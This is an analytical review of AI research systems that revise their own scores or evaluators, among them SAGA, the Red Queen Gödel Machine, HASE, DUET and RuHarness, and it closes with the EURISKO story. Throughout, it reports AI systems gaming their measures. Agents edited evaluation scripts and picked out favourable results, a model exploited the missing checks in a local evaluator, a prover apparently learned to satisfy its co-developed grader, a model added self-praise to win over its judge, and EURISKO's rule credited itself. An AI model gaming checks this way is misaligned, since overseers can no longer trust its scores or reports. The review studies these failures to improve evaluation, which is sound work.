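Chen and colleagues tried their approach on RNA design, where the task is to find a sequence that folds into a given shape. A strand of RNA folds as its bases pair with one another. In some shapes, called pseudoknots, the pairs cross, like brackets in the order ( [ ) ]. The old evaluator was a folding program whose output can't represent crossing pairs, so it could never certify a design for a pseudoknot, however long the search ran. Chen and colleagues prove this before running anything, which makes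 it an unusually exact case of the verifier gap.

The proof applies only to the old evaluator. The old designer might have produced a pseudoknot without the evaluator detecting it, but in a separate test the designer solved none of 60 targets.

A new design procedure then solved 43 of the 60 targets according to pKiss, a program that can predict pseudoknots and had guided the procedure's search. Only 2 of those 43 designs also passed under a second program, ProbKnot, and only one passed under all three programs on the panel. The audit used held-out programs, but Chen and colleagues had already used the targets during development.

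Even if ProbKnot was too strict, that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An existing design program that didn't optimise for pKiss solved the same 43 targets according to pKiss, and ProbKnot confirmed 26 of its designs. The new procedure had mostly learned to satisfy pKiss. Judged by pKiss alone, the two programs would have looked equally good.

Chen and colleagues then built a version that had to satisfy pKiss and ProbKnot together during the search. In its first five runs, between 3 and 8 of its 60 designs passed all three programs. But in a later comparison it did no better than an undirected search with the same allowance; the difference over 300 paired trials was exactly zero. The audit reports six findings separately, so readers can see this failure as well as the successes.

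An audit that nothing can pass might be insensitive, so the researchers also tested design procedures written by AI models. On 951 paired cases that both kinds of procedure had solved during the search, the third program, ShapeKnots, confirmed 29.3% of the designs from the AI-written procedures and 9.5% of those from the researchers' own. The AI-written procedures also queried the folding programs less often. However, the comparison included only the two of six AI-written procedures that had run without timeouts, so the result may not hold for AI-written procedures in general.

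The programs used to judge the designs are themselves inaccurate. Of 80 natural pseudoknots, pKiss recovered 20%, ShapeKnots 11% and ProbKnot 4%. The programs also share assumptions about the energy of folding, and pKiss and ShapeKnots tend to agree. They may reject designs that fold correctly, or all accept one that doesn't, and nobody made the molecules to check. The experiment gives strong evidence that the 43 successes depended on the program used in the search, but it doesn't show how many of those designs would fail in a laboratory.

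Their criticism of Wang and Buehler is fair, since the protein study reports no judge outside the search. But the protein law had to fit measurements, so it could not exploit a prediction program's errors as the RNA procedure did. It could still have fitted peculiarities of the proteins used in the search. Testing it on proteins that neither the Builder nor the Breaker had used would show whether it did.

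Even the exact side of the audit depends on an assumed aim. Chen and colleagues could assume that people want to design pseudoknots. An agent can always find something that its old measure ignores and its new one rewards. For example, an agent could prove that validation loss doesn't measure the length of a model's answers, then propose to score models by length. The proof would be sound, but the agent would still need evidence that users wanted longer answers.

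## Experiments with agents that write new objectives

Most AI systems that design molecules optimize scores that people chose. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists common ones, such as predicted binding strength and ease of synthesis, and notes that they "remain proxies for the real scientific goal". SAGA, which Du and colleagues built, lets language models write new scores during the search. Its developers also had some of its designs tested in a laboratory, which provides some evidence that doesn't depend on the scores.

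### How SAGA changes its scores

A person starts SAGA by writing a goal in plain language, such as finding antibiotics that are potent, safe and easy to make, and can add background information and starting scores. Four modules then take turns. The planner turns the goal into measurable objectives. The implementer finds or writes a program to calculate each one, and if it can't find a reliable method, the planner has to revise the objective. The optimizer searches for candidates with high scores. The analyzer studies those candidates, reports what is going wrong and decides whether to stop. If the run continues, the planner uses the report to set objectives for the next round.

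The optimizer runs the inner search. In the antibiotic task, it keeps 120 molecules at a time. A language model combines promising molecules into new ones, and the optimizer keeps the best that aren't too similar to one another. It multiplies each molecule's scores, so one very low score is hard to make up for elsewhere. For example, three scores of 0.5 multiply to 0.125, which beats scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.081. Multiplying the scores does not penalize flaws in properties that have no score.

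People can be involved at three levels. In co-pilot mode, scientists review both the proposed objectives and the analysis. In semi-pilot mode they review only the analysis, and in autopilot mode they review neither. At the end, another agent can compare the candidates from every round against the original goal, so the team doesn't have to lose its earlier designs if a change of objective turns out to be bad.

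### Antibiotics

The antibiotic search began with five scores: predicted activity against bacteria, predicted safety for human cells, novelty, the absence of structures found in known antibiotics, and similarity to compounds that chemists can buy. In one autopilot run, the first round raised average predicted activity from 0.0008 to 0.1051. Average drug-likeness, which combines properties such as size and solubility in a number from 0 to 1, fell by 0.054, to 0.725. With the outer loop switched off, SAGA keeps the same five scores, and the search continues to raise predicted activity in ways that worsen unscored properties.

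The analyzer in the autopilot run reported that the more active molecules tended to be larger and less drug-like, and that many contained groups the body breaks down quickly. The planner responded with new scores for drug-likeness and metabolic stability. The drug-likeness score is the standard score with a penalty for complexity. A molecule with a standard score of 0.70 would drop to about 0.51 if it exceeded the limits by two flexible bonds and 50 units of weight.

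The diagnosis was reasonable but overstated. The analyzer described a correlation of −0.37 between activity and drug-likeness as strong, although it accounts for only about 14% of the variation. The average drug-likeness of 0.725 was also well above the 0.5 that Du and colleagues required in their final evaluation, so the agent was correcting the trend before it had done much harm.

The agent had also been told to look for good drug-likeness and a suitable molecular weight, neither of which was among the starting scores. Adding those scores is useful work, but the people who wrote the instructions already knew that these properties mattered.

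This affects the comparison with the fixed-objective version. Du and colleagues judged the final molecules by eleven computed measures that they withheld from SAGA during the search. Four closely matched starting scores, and a fifth was the standard drug-likeness formula, which SAGA soon added in all three modes. The full system could therefore optimise drug-likeness directly, unlike the fixed version. A harder test would start the fixed version with every score that the instructions hinted at.

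The objectives SAGA proposed after the first iteration did not obviously improve results on the eleven measures. They may still have helped, since none of these measures is a direct test of metabolic stability.

The laboratory experiments tested 28 compounds against the bacterium *E. coli*. (The paper's supplement names a different target, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which may be left over from an earlier version.) Each compound was combined with polymyxin B nonapeptide, which weakens the bacterium's outer membrane and lets other molecules through. Four compounds strongly inhibited growth, and one of them had little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose.

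That compound is a reasonable starting point for a drug, but it is still some way from an antibiotic that works by itself. Much of the difficulty with bacteria like *E. coli* is getting a drug through the outer membrane, and none of SAGA's scores for this task measured that separately.

The tests also provide little evidence of whether changing the objectives helped. A human expert chose the compounds for the laboratory to test from close relatives of SAGA's designs that two suppliers could make. One of the two sets of compounds came entirely from co-pilot runs, in which scientists had reviewed the objectives. None of the compounds came from the fixed-objective version, so nobody knows how many of its designs would have worked after the same expert selection.

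A comparison of that size might not have settled the question anyway. Suppose the researchers had tested 28 compounds from the fixed version and none had worked. If the two versions were equally good, a split as lopsided as four to none would still occur by chance about one time in nine.

### Three nanobodies that bind

Nanobodies are small antibody fragments. In this task they had to bind to PD-L1, a protein that many tumours use to hide from the immune system. The search began with scores from programs that predict protein structures, along with measures such as the number of hydrogen bonds between the nanobody and its target. Du and colleagues had 24 designs made, and three bound to PD-L1. The best had a dissociation constant of 300 nanomolar (lower means tighter binding).

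They then tested which scores distinguished the three binders from the 21 failures. No single score did so at the 5% significance level, but the combined score SAGA had built did (p = 0.03). They conclude that SAGA's changes can produce better predictors as well as better designs.

Pairing each of the three binders with each of the 21 failures gives 63 pairs. In an exact two-sided test without ties, a p-value of 0.03 means that the binder had the better score in about 56 of them. A single score that got 54 pairs right would have failed the test, with a p-value of 0.052. So the combined score may have beaten the best single score by only a couple of pairs.

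The researchers would also need a different control to show that SAGA's changes improved the predictor. They would have to compare its final combination of scores with the one it started from, preferably on new nanobodies. Averaging several weak predictors usually gives a better one, because their errors partly cancel. If four scores carry the same faint signal and have independent errors of the same size, their average has half the error of each. A combination of the starting scores might therefore have separated the binders just as well.

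In SAGA's favour, if the researchers used the combined score to choose which designs to test, the 24 designs would all have had fairly high scores, which makes it harder to tell them apart by score.

People supplied some of the important ideas. In co-pilot mode, a scientist saw that the predicted structure was uncertain in the loop that does much of the binding, and asked for designs in which the loop forms a helix. In semi-pilot mode, the scientist asked only for a more reliable structure there, and SAGA proposed the helix rule itself. The published autopilot transcript contains no helix rule. The tightest binder has a helix in that loop, so human feedback probably contributed to its design.

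### A different measure of supply risk

The magnet task comes closest to an agent telling scientists that they chose the wrong measure. The scientists wanted permanent magnets that don't depend on scarce materials. They measured supply risk with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of each country's percentage share of an element's reserves. An element found in only one country scores 10,000, and one spread equally over ten countries scores 1,000. Anything below 1,500 counts as low risk.

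A material's score is the average HHI of its elements, weighted by mass, so a small amount of a risky element can have little effect on the score. Suppose a magnet is 5% a rare earth with an HHI of 6,000 and 95% other metals with an HHI of 1,200. Its score is 1,440, which passes, even though a factory that can't get the rare earth can't make the magnet.

In the third round of a semi-pilot run, SAGA proposed an elemental criticality index that penalises rare earths directly. Du and colleagues say it may have advantages over the HHI. That seems right here, because one aim was to avoid rare earths. But they don't test it as a measure of supply risk in general, and a material can depend on a scarce element that isn't a rare earth. Comparing both indices with records of past shortages would show which one predicts shortages better.

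### New scores with new faults

Some of the scores SAGA wrote are themselves flawed. One task was to design stretches of DNA that switch on genes in liver cells but not in blood or nerve cells. In an autopilot run, the planner added a score that divides predicted activity in blood cells by predicted activity in liver cells, where lower is better. But predicted activity can be negative. If blood activity is −1, a sequence with a liver activity of 2 scores −0.5, while one with a liver activity of 0.25 scores −4. The sequence that barely works in the liver therefore gets the better score. A separate score rewarded high liver activity, which may have reduced the effect of this flaw.

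In the superhard-materials task, the planner wrote a penalty for chemically unstable compounds, based on formation energy, where a positive value indicates instability. The published formula is too lenient just above zero. If the weight for unstable compounds is twice that for stable ones, a compound at +0.05 gets a penalty of 0.005, while one at −0.05 gets about 0.12. The scientist had approved the analysis behind the penalty, but in semi-pilot mode nobody reviews the formulas.

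SAGA also designed processes for separating butanol from water. In a co-pilot run, the analyzer found that 4 of 50 designs let the mixture through unseparated and still got a perfect score for recovering both components. But another recovery score that SAGA wrote in the same mode would also give those designs a perfect score, because a single unseparated stream contains all of the butanol and all of the water.

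The clearest case of a revision that backfired comes from the same task. In the first round of one run, the average purity of the designs was 0.96. The planner then added a reward for simple processes, and average purity fell to 0.71. In the third round it halved the weight on simplicity, and purity recovered only to 0.77. When an agent used the latest weights to choose the 50 best designs from all three rounds, 36 came from the first round, before simplicity was rewarded. Unstable training may explain part of the drop, since the program that designed the processes had to learn from scratch in every round. The revisions were still of some use, because the eight highest-scoring designs came from the third round.

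SAGA can also fail to act on good advice. In the autopilot DNA run, the analyzer twice recommended a score for motifs, the short DNA patterns that liver proteins attach to, as the instructions had also suggested. The planner never added one, but the analyzer still approved the final objectives. In co-pilot mode, a scientist insisted on including motifs. Across the autopilot runs, almost 89% of the proposed objectives were statistical rather than biological.

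The DNA task provides some evidence that the new scores are useful outside SAGA. When Du and colleagues gave them to TextGrad, a different optimisation program, its designs improved on several measures. Those measures were also computed, as they were for the materials and separation processes, and only the antibiotics and nanobodies were tested in a laboratory.

### Did any run change its aim?

SAGA's planner and analyzer receive the person's goal at the start of every round, and no module can edit it. In the published runs, only the proxies, weights and thresholds changed, along with the programs that calculate them. Adding drug-likeness to the antibiotic scores, or replacing the HHI, is a claim about how to measure something people had already asked for.

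The nanobody task shows how much a change of proxy can still matter. A nanobody could bind tightly to PD-L1 in the wrong place and do nothing against a tumour. In semi-pilot mode, a scientist told SAGA that the binding loop had to touch the part of PD-L1 that matters for treatment, and the planner wrote scores to measure this. The goal mentioned cancer therapy from the beginning, so the aim did not change, but the new scores matched that aim much more closely than a general binding score.

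The agents had more freedom to decide what counted as good enough. In one antibiotic run, the analyzer wrote its own quality criteria and reported that only 8 of 120 molecules met them all. In autopilot mode, the analyzer also decides when the goal has been met. A lenient analyzer could therefore end a run early and call it a success. This is one reason it matters that the researchers kept control of the final evaluation.

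### Letting the scores vote

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) object in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* that systems like SAGA usually replace one objective with the next. This is only partly fair, since SAGA works with several scores at once and often keeps old ones. But it does drop some, such as a novelty score that the DNA planner introduced in its second round and had removed by the third.

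Their own system keeps every score and combines them by voting. Its task was to write programs that solve 3-SAT puzzles, in which a solver must set many variables to true or false to satisfy all of a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. A program that is fast on small puzzles may be useless on large ones, and testing on large ones takes a lot of computation, so the choice of score matters a great deal. Language models wrote the 414 programs and nearly all of the 42 scores.

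Each score ranks all the programs. A score's weight in the vote depends on how well its ranking agrees with the others, and shrinks by a tenth with each round of age:

weight ∝ (median agreement with the other scores, or zero if negative) × 0.9^(age in rounds)

For example, a three-round-old score with a median agreement of 0.8 has a weight of 0.58 before scaling, and a new one with an agreement of 0.3 has a weight of 0.3. The final ranking is the weighted average of the individual rankings. A supervising agent can then raise or lower the weights.

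The vote exposed at least one misleading score, an expert score that predicted performance on large puzzles from results on smaller ones. It ranked one program second, although nobody had tested that program on puzzles with more than 320 variables; the vote ranked it 172nd. The expert score ranked another program only sixth, although that program had already solved puzzles with 1,810 variables. Over time the models also moved from writing scores that extrapolate to ones that reward results on large puzzles. Here the agents replaced a proxy with a better one, for a reason that anyone could check by running the programs.

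Zhang and colleagues compared ways of scoring using a separate measure that they chose themselves. It was the largest puzzle size, in variables, at which a program solved more than half of 100 puzzles within a set budget. Every search started from a program that reached 453 variables.

| How the search ranked programs | Largest size solved | New programs tried |
|---|---|---|
| Full voting system | 1,280 | 166 |
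| Voting without the supervising agent | 905 | 166 |
| Expert score, never changed (first run) | 2,560 | 166 |
| Expert score, never changed (second run) | 640 | 166 |
| One score written by a language model, never changed | 905 | 62 |

The best result came from a search that used an expert's score and never changed it. That search also produced the fastest program at 2,560 variables, with a median of 497,000 steps against 655,000 for the leading program from the voting system. But a second run with the same score did poorly, and the two runs differed from each other more than either differed from the voting system. One or two runs of each kind are too few to show which approach is better. They do show that a search can get a good result without writing new scores when an expert has already supplied a decent one.

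Zhang and colleagues point out that if most of the scores share a mistake, voting gives them more weight because they agree, and the same language model wrote all the scores created during the search. The formula also gives a weight of zero to a score that disagrees with most of the others. The supervising agent can't raise that weight, because it adjusts weights by multiplying them.

This would have been a serious problem for the team that tested models on long reports. Suppose its four latest tests rank the models alike, and the original 200 questions, the only test that could expose the drift, rank them in an unrelated order. The original questions would have almost no weight in a vote, and after five rounds their age would reduce that weight by another 41%.

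Zhang and colleagues kept their own measure out of the vote, so it could not be outvoted in this way. In early trials with fewer restrictions, agents drifted from the goal, edited the evaluation scripts and picked out favourable results. The researchers then fixed the agents' roles and limited which files each could change.

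## Experiments with evaluators replaced under an outside check

Zhang and colleagues kept their final measure away from the agents, but used it only to compare finished searches. Researchers can also use a protected measure during a search to decide whether a new evaluator should replace the old one. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way, introduced in June 2026 and later revised. The system is a Gödel machine that uses test results instead of proofs. "Red Queen" refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species have to keep evolving because their competitors do.

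The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace holds the code and prompts for several agents, such as one that writes papers, one that reviews them, and a third that edits the workspace to make a new version. A search for better paper writers goes like this:

1. The system freezes one reviewer, which grades every paper the writers produce.
2. Edits to the workspaces create new versions of the reviewer. The system tests these challengers on a fixed set of papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
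3. At a checkpoint, the system compares the frozen reviewer with the challengers on those labels. The highest scorer takes over, and a tie leaves the old reviewer in place.
4. If the reviewer changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one.

The comparison uses a cautious score that the reviewer's true accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding, given its results so far. A reviewer that is right on 9 of 10 papers scores about 0.64. One that is right on 85 of 100 scores about 0.78 and wins because it has been tested on more papers.

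When the system replaces an evaluator, it has to erase the scores the old one gave. Suppose a lenient evaluator accepted 18 of 20 papers from one writer, and a stricter successor accepts 12 of 20 from another. The first writer may look better only because its evaluator was more lenient. After a replacement, the new evaluator marks a writer's saved papers if the search returns to that writer. When Iacob and colleagues switched the erasing off, new evaluators barely changed the ranking of the agents.

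Checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, which limits the extra marking. In a search with 12,288 evaluations, the system re-marks at most 24,576 old results. If it re-marked everything after every evaluation, the total could reach about 75 million.

### How much accuracy a replacement can lose

Let Q be an evaluator's accuracy on the full set of fixed labels, and suppose the system's estimate of Q is never wrong by more than η. If the evaluator with the highest estimate takes over, then:

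Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

For example, suppose the old reviewer is right on 80% of the labels and η is 3 percentage points. With bad luck, the old reviewer could look 77% accurate. A challenger that is really 74.5% accurate could look 77.5% accurate with good luck and replace it. Accuracy would then fall by 5.5 points, and no single replacement could lower it by more than 6.

Losses can build up over many replacements if the system discards its estimates and draws new ones at each checkpoint. The reviewer that just won could next be estimated at only 71.5% accuracy and lose to one estimated at 72% whose true accuracy is 69%. In the worst case, ten replacements could lower accuracy from 80% to about 20%, even though each one stayed within the bound.

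Keeping the estimates prevents this. If a reviewer wins with an estimate of 77.5% and keeps it, the next challenger needs an estimate above 77.5%, so its true accuracy must be above 74.5%. The total loss stays within 6 points however many replacements follow. The Red Queen system is closer to this case, because it keeps its results on the fixed labels through every replacement and adds to them.

Both calculations assume that every estimate is within 3 points of the truth, which gets harder to ensure as the number of challengers grows. If the system tests hundreds, the winner is likely to be one it overrated.

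Testing every candidate on all the labels makes η zero. Each replacement must then raise the number of correct answers by at least one, so 100 labels allow at most 100 replacements. But Q covers only those 100 papers. A reviewer that judges 80% of all papers correctly could easily score 76% or 84% on a sample of 100, and the bound doesn't cover that error.

### A small lead in coding

Iacob and colleagues compared the Red Queen search with HGM-H, a similar search whose evaluators never change. One comparison used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Both searches could run the benchmark's tests on each program. The Red Queen search also had a code reviewer, which was tested against a fixed set of programs known to pass or fail.

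The Red Queen search's best coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks and the baseline's passed 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks out of 28. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166, though the Red Queen search reached its score with less computation.

The researchers' own records also make it doubtful that better reviewing produced the DeepSWE lead. The winning coder appeared after the reviewer had been replaced three times, when the reviewers in use were still approving nearly everything. Every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the programs that failed their tests. These reviewers' scores on the fixed labels had been rising, but not enough to make the reviewers useful.

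The last reviewer was better at rejecting bad work, but it also rejected a lot of good work. Among programs that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of those that failed, compared with 85% for its predecessors, and 47% of those that passed, compared with 89%.

Work on the extra reviewer may also have improved the coder, since 83% of the accepted code changes in the DeepSWE search affected parts that the two shared. The difference was only two tasks, however, so it could also be due to luck.

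### Writers with no labels of their own

A program either passes its tests or fails them, but there is no correct verdict on a newly written paper. The fixed labels can show that a reviewer agrees with past human decisions, but not that a new paper is good, so the writer depends entirely on whichever reviewer is in use. Because scores from different periods aren't comparable, the system has no overall best writer.

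Iacob and colleagues therefore had four automated reviewers judge papers from the finished writers. On average, the reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those from the baseline's writer. Finding the best Red Queen writer took about five times as much computation as finding the baseline's, but an earlier Red Queen writer that took about the same computation as the baseline's had 38.8% of its papers accepted.

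One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself. Without it, the acceptance rates are 44% for the new writer against 26%, so the new writer's advantage doesn't depend on that reviewer. But the four reviewers' acceptance rates for the same writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%, and no human expert read any of the papers. The result is good evidence that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but much weaker evidence that the papers were good.

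The same study has a worrying result on mathematical proofs. The system used proofs that people had marked to develop a grader, and it developed a prover that had to satisfy the grader in use at the time. Three graders then marked each prover's attempts at 20 olympiad problems. The table shows how many proofs received full marks.

| Prover | Existing automatic grader | Baseline's grader | Red Queen grader |
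|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by people | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| From the baseline search | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| From the Red Queen search | 8 | 9 | 12 |

The graders gave the same totals for the first two provers, but the grader developed alongside the third prover gave that prover a higher total than the others did. This grader was also the most accurate on proofs that people had marked. It may have correctly accepted three or four good proofs that the others rejected, but it seems more likely that the prover had learned what the graders developed alongside it would accept. People would have to mark the disputed proofs to determine which explanation is right.

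### Correcting a taste for machine-written papers

The baseline's reviewer accepted 45% of the human-written papers in its test, but 64% to 86% of the papers by the three AI writers. To correct this kind of preference, Iacob and colleagues added a penalty. When a reviewer was replaced, the machine-written papers it had accepted went into a pool, and later reviewers earned points for rejecting them. Those rejections made up a quarter of a reviewer's score. Accepting papers that people had accepted made up half, and rejecting papers that people had rejected made up the other quarter.

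The search then chose a reviewer that accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of the Red Queen writers' papers. Its accuracy on held-out human papers was 80%, down from 84% for the reviewer it replaced. Those percentages imply that the old reviewer accepted 38 of 50 papers that people had accepted, and the new reviewer accepted 31. Of 50 papers that people had rejected, the old reviewer accepted four and the new reviewer accepted one. Most of the drop in acceptances was therefore among papers that people had accepted.

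Equal acceptance rates would be fair only if the two groups of papers were equally good, and nobody checked that. The AI writers worked from the titles and abstracts of existing papers, so their versions could well have been worse. The penalty also treats every paper in the pool as bad, including any that earned a place on merit. A reviewer that learned to recognise and reject all machine-written prose would get the maximum score on that part. The fixed labels wouldn't reveal this bias because they cover only human papers.

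The winning reviewer doesn't seem to have done this deliberately. Its instructions, which are reasonable for any paper, are to look for a clear contribution, sound methods and claims backed by evidence, and not to be swayed by fluent writing.

### What the ablations support

Iacob and colleagues tested what replacing the reviewer contributes by comparing runs with and without replacements, using a smaller model. When the reviewer never changed, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's test papers and could no longer distinguish the good ones from the bad. Reviewer accuracy reached 78% in that run and 91% in a run that allowed replacements.

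This is the study's strongest evidence for replacing evaluators, though both figures come from the labels used to choose the reviewers, which makes the chosen reviewers look more accurate than they are. Adding the pool of wrongly favoured papers raised accuracy to 95%, and removing the erasing step lowered it to 93%, but those figures are uncertain by around 10 points.

The evidence from proofs is less clear. Provers from the full system averaged 3.60 out of 7 and those from a version without replacements averaged 2.64, but their ranges of uncertainty overlapped. Another version let new graders develop without replacing the one in use. Its best grader matched human marks 65.7% of the time, close to the full system's 67.3%. A team could therefore develop a better grader in the background and have people inspect it before it affects the search.

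### An evaluator that cheating helped to repair

HASE, a system from July 2026, changes its evaluator only after finding that the evaluator made a mistake. The AI model may edit HASE's local evaluator but not its trusted one. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the system on a puzzle in which the model has to pack circles into a square without letting them overlap or cross the edges.

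In the HASE experiment, the local evaluator was deliberately set up without checks for two required conditions. The model soon found an arrangement that scored 35.46 locally and zero on the trusted evaluator. HASE stored the arrangement as a test case and rewarded edits to the local evaluator that brought it into agreement with the trusted one. The first accepted edit added both missing checks, and the local score fell to a believable 2.607.

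The model then got another invalid arrangement past the repaired evaluator, which accepted overlaps smaller than 10⁻⁸ although the puzzle allowed only 10⁻¹². This was hardly cheating in the ordinary sense, since the overlaps were too small to see, but the trusted evaluator still gave the arrangement zero. After a second repair tightened the limit, the search reached 2.635983, matching the best result from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system.

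Under the rule, the model has little to gain from weakening its own test. It gains nothing by editing the evaluator unless the two scores already disagree, and a repair has to fix more of the recorded disagreements without breaking cases that worked before. But a repair guarantees agreement only on the cases seen so far, as the second failure showed. Good solutions that the local evaluator wrongly rejects are harder to find, because they may never reach the trusted evaluator if the system sends it mainly top-scoring solutions.

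Luo and colleagues could also assume that the trusted evaluator was right, which is safe when the task is packing circles into a square. If the trusted evaluator were a panel of experts, HASE would copy the panel's mistakes as closely as its good judgements.

### Revising a grader without answers

Two systems from October 2026 depend less on an outside verdict. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) improves both an agent that does a task and a grader that marks it, revising their instructions in turn. Another agent writes the revisions. It reads the grader's report, checks it against the actual work, such as an edited spreadsheet, and may search the web for good practice. It sees no correct answers or human marks. *DUET* uses a separate labelled set only to decide which versions to keep and when to stop.

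The researchers measured how often the graders gave the better of two outputs the higher score. This rate rose from 68.4% to 78.5% on a set of professional tasks and from 67.9% to 75.0% on financial questions. On two other benchmarks, it rose by less than one percentage point.

When Gao and colleagues ran the professional tasks for a fixed 50 rounds without the labelled set, the grader still improved, reaching 74.0%, and the agent did about as well as in the full version. Both differences from the full version were within the variation between runs. So a grader can improve without labelled answers, at least for a while.

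Revision can also make the grader worse. DUET normally returns to tasks whose scores have changed recently. When it took the financial tasks in a fixed order instead, the final grader picked the better output 62.7% of the time, down from 67.9% at the start. Removing the limit on the number of edits per revision gave a final result of 67.2%, also below the starting figure. Someone watching only the grader's own scores might not have noticed either decline.

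The agent's improvement may not depend much on the grader's. In one test, the researchers started DUET with instructions that told the grader to be biased and ignore accuracy. The grader hardly improved, from 68.0% to 68.8%, but the agent's score rose from 91.1% to 95.8%. Some of the benefit probably came from the agent that wrote the revisions, which could examine the work and look things up.

### Changing the diagnosis and keeping the goal

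RuHarness, the system in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), keeps the definition of success fixed and revises a list of faults for the agent to work on. This list is less central than a grader. One fault might be that the agent did not run the program it had just written. A judge marks which faults appear in each run without knowing whether the agent succeeded, and the system then checks which faults are more common in failed runs. A fault that appeared in 12 of 20 failed runs (60%) and 3 of 30 successful ones (10%) would probably be worth fixing.

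The list gains and loses items as the agent improves. In one run, it first included a check that programs had been run at all, and later a check that the finished file existed under the right name. The system accepts a resulting change to the agent only if it raises the agent's success rate by more than five points on separate validation tasks.

The full system averaged 53.7% on held-out tasks, compared with 45.8% with no list of faults and 44.4% with a list that never changed. The last two scores are too close to show that an old list is worse than none, but both are well below the full system's. An out-of-date list can waste effort on faults the agent no longer has, even when everyone still agrees about the goal.

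All four systems are sometimes described as evolving their evaluation, but they give up different amounts of control.

| System | What it can revise | What checks the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The reviewer or grader that guides the search | Fixed labels, plus a changing penalty in some searches |
| HASE | A local scoring program | A trusted evaluator at the end of each phase |
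| DUET | The grader's instructions | The work itself, with labels used only to choose versions |
| RuHarness | The list of faults to work on | Success on separate validation tasks |

An automated researcher should need the least permission for changes like RuHarness's, because a bad list of faults can't turn a failed task into a success. Replacing a grader for work that has no labels of its own calls for much more caution.

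### Systems that reward themselves

A self-rewarding system goes further, since the model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own verdicts. This sometimes works. *Grad2Reward* (2026) used a small model as its own judge and reports results on four benchmarks close to those from outside judges up to 20 times the model's size. People can often recognise a better answer than they would have written, and a model may be able to as well.

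A judge's bias becomes a problem when the model being judged can exploit it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict what an agent will see after it acts. The model could raise its score by adding phrases that praised its own prediction, without making the prediction more accurate. The developers responded by basing part of the reward on a program that checks correctness by fixed rules, which praise can't influence.

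A small bias can spread quickly through a model's answers. Suppose a tenth of the answers contain self-praise, and the judge always prefers these to answers without it. The model writes two answers at a time and learns to imitate the one the judge prefers. After one round, 19% of its answers contain self-praise, which is the chance that at least one of the two original answers did. After five rounds the figure is 97%. The judge's scores rise throughout, but the answers may be no better.

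An outside check doesn't prevent every failure. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), models trained on programming problems improved and then collapsed, even though a separate program marked each answer right or wrong. Most of that evidence comes from one family of models and one training method. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related danger, model collapse, in which models that train repeatedly on their own output lose the variety of the original data. Outside tests at least let a team see the decline and go back to an earlier version.

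### When the fixed labels are wrong

The bound on replacements protects agreement with the labels, even when the labels are wrong. Suppose people labelled 100 papers and wrongly rejected 20 good ones because the topics were unfashionable. A reviewer that judged every paper correctly would match 80 labels. A second reviewer with the same bias as the labellers might match all 20 wrong labels and 75 of the other 80, for a total of 95. The system would replace the first reviewer with the second and record an improvement from 80% to 95%, while true accuracy fell from 100% to 75%. Collecting more labels from the same people wouldn't correct the bias.

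Random labeling errors do less harm than errors with a pattern. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, a reviewer that is 90% accurate will match about 82% of them, and one that is 80% accurate will match about 74%. The better reviewer still tends to score higher, but the gap narrows from ten points to eight, so detecting it takes more labels. A team that doubts its labels should therefore check whether the errors have a pattern, perhaps by asking people with different views to relabel a sample.

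Labels can also be accurate but too narrow. In the Red Queen experiment they covered only human-written papers, but the reviewers had to judge machine-written ones during the search. The grader that favoured its own side's prover had the same problem, since the human-marked proofs came from elsewhere. People could fix this by regularly marking a few of the search's products, especially those on which graders disagree. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that even good labels confine an evaluator to the judgements already in them. If human graders would mark down an unfamiliar but valid kind of proof, their labels can't teach an automated grader to accept it, which is another example of the verifier gap.

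It also matters which human marks a system counts. When the team that tested models on long reports cut its 200 questions to 120, its marking program's agreement with people rose from 95% to 99% on the questions it still covered. Out of all 200 questions, however, the program could now match at most 119 human marks, or 60%. A Red Queen rule would have blocked the change only if the team had measured agreement over all 200 questions.

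Labels go out of date because they record people's past decisions, which makes them more like a fixed rule than an outside fact. A test can be rerun to check whether a program works correctly today. But a paper's acceptance at a conference depends on what reviewers currently expect, and a label from three years ago doesn't reflect any change since then.

Replacing the labels weakens the guarantee. Iacob and colleagues' bound for a changing test subtracts a further amount, δ, which is the most that the change could move any evaluator's score. If η is 3 points and δ is 5, one update could lower the score by 11 points, and a series of updates could lower it further, even if the system kept all its old estimates. A team can limit the loss by using both the old and new labels for a while and checking where they rank evaluators differently. People with no stake in either evaluator should then review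 those cases, because the system has no other way to tell better labels from labels that happen to favor the challenger.

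## What research agents have been observed to do with their measures

The systems that replace their own evaluators follow rules that their developers wrote in advance. Agents also change or get around their measures when nobody has planned for it. An early case is EURISKO, a discovery program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. EURISKO worked from rules of thumb, such as looking at the extreme cases of any concept that had proved useful. Each rule had a numerical rating of its worth. The program stored its rules in the same form as the concepts they dealt with, so a rule could alter other rules, including the ones for judging what was worthwhile. When a conjecture turned out to be valuable, the program raised the worth of the rules recorded as having produced it.

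One rule that EURISKO had written soon reached almost the highest worth possible, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. He watched it run and found that whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO's rules could reach all of its code and so could have undone an ordinary safeguard, so Lenat eventually protected a small part of the program that no rule could change. Another rule proposed deleting every rule the program had written, and was itself one of the first rules it deleted.

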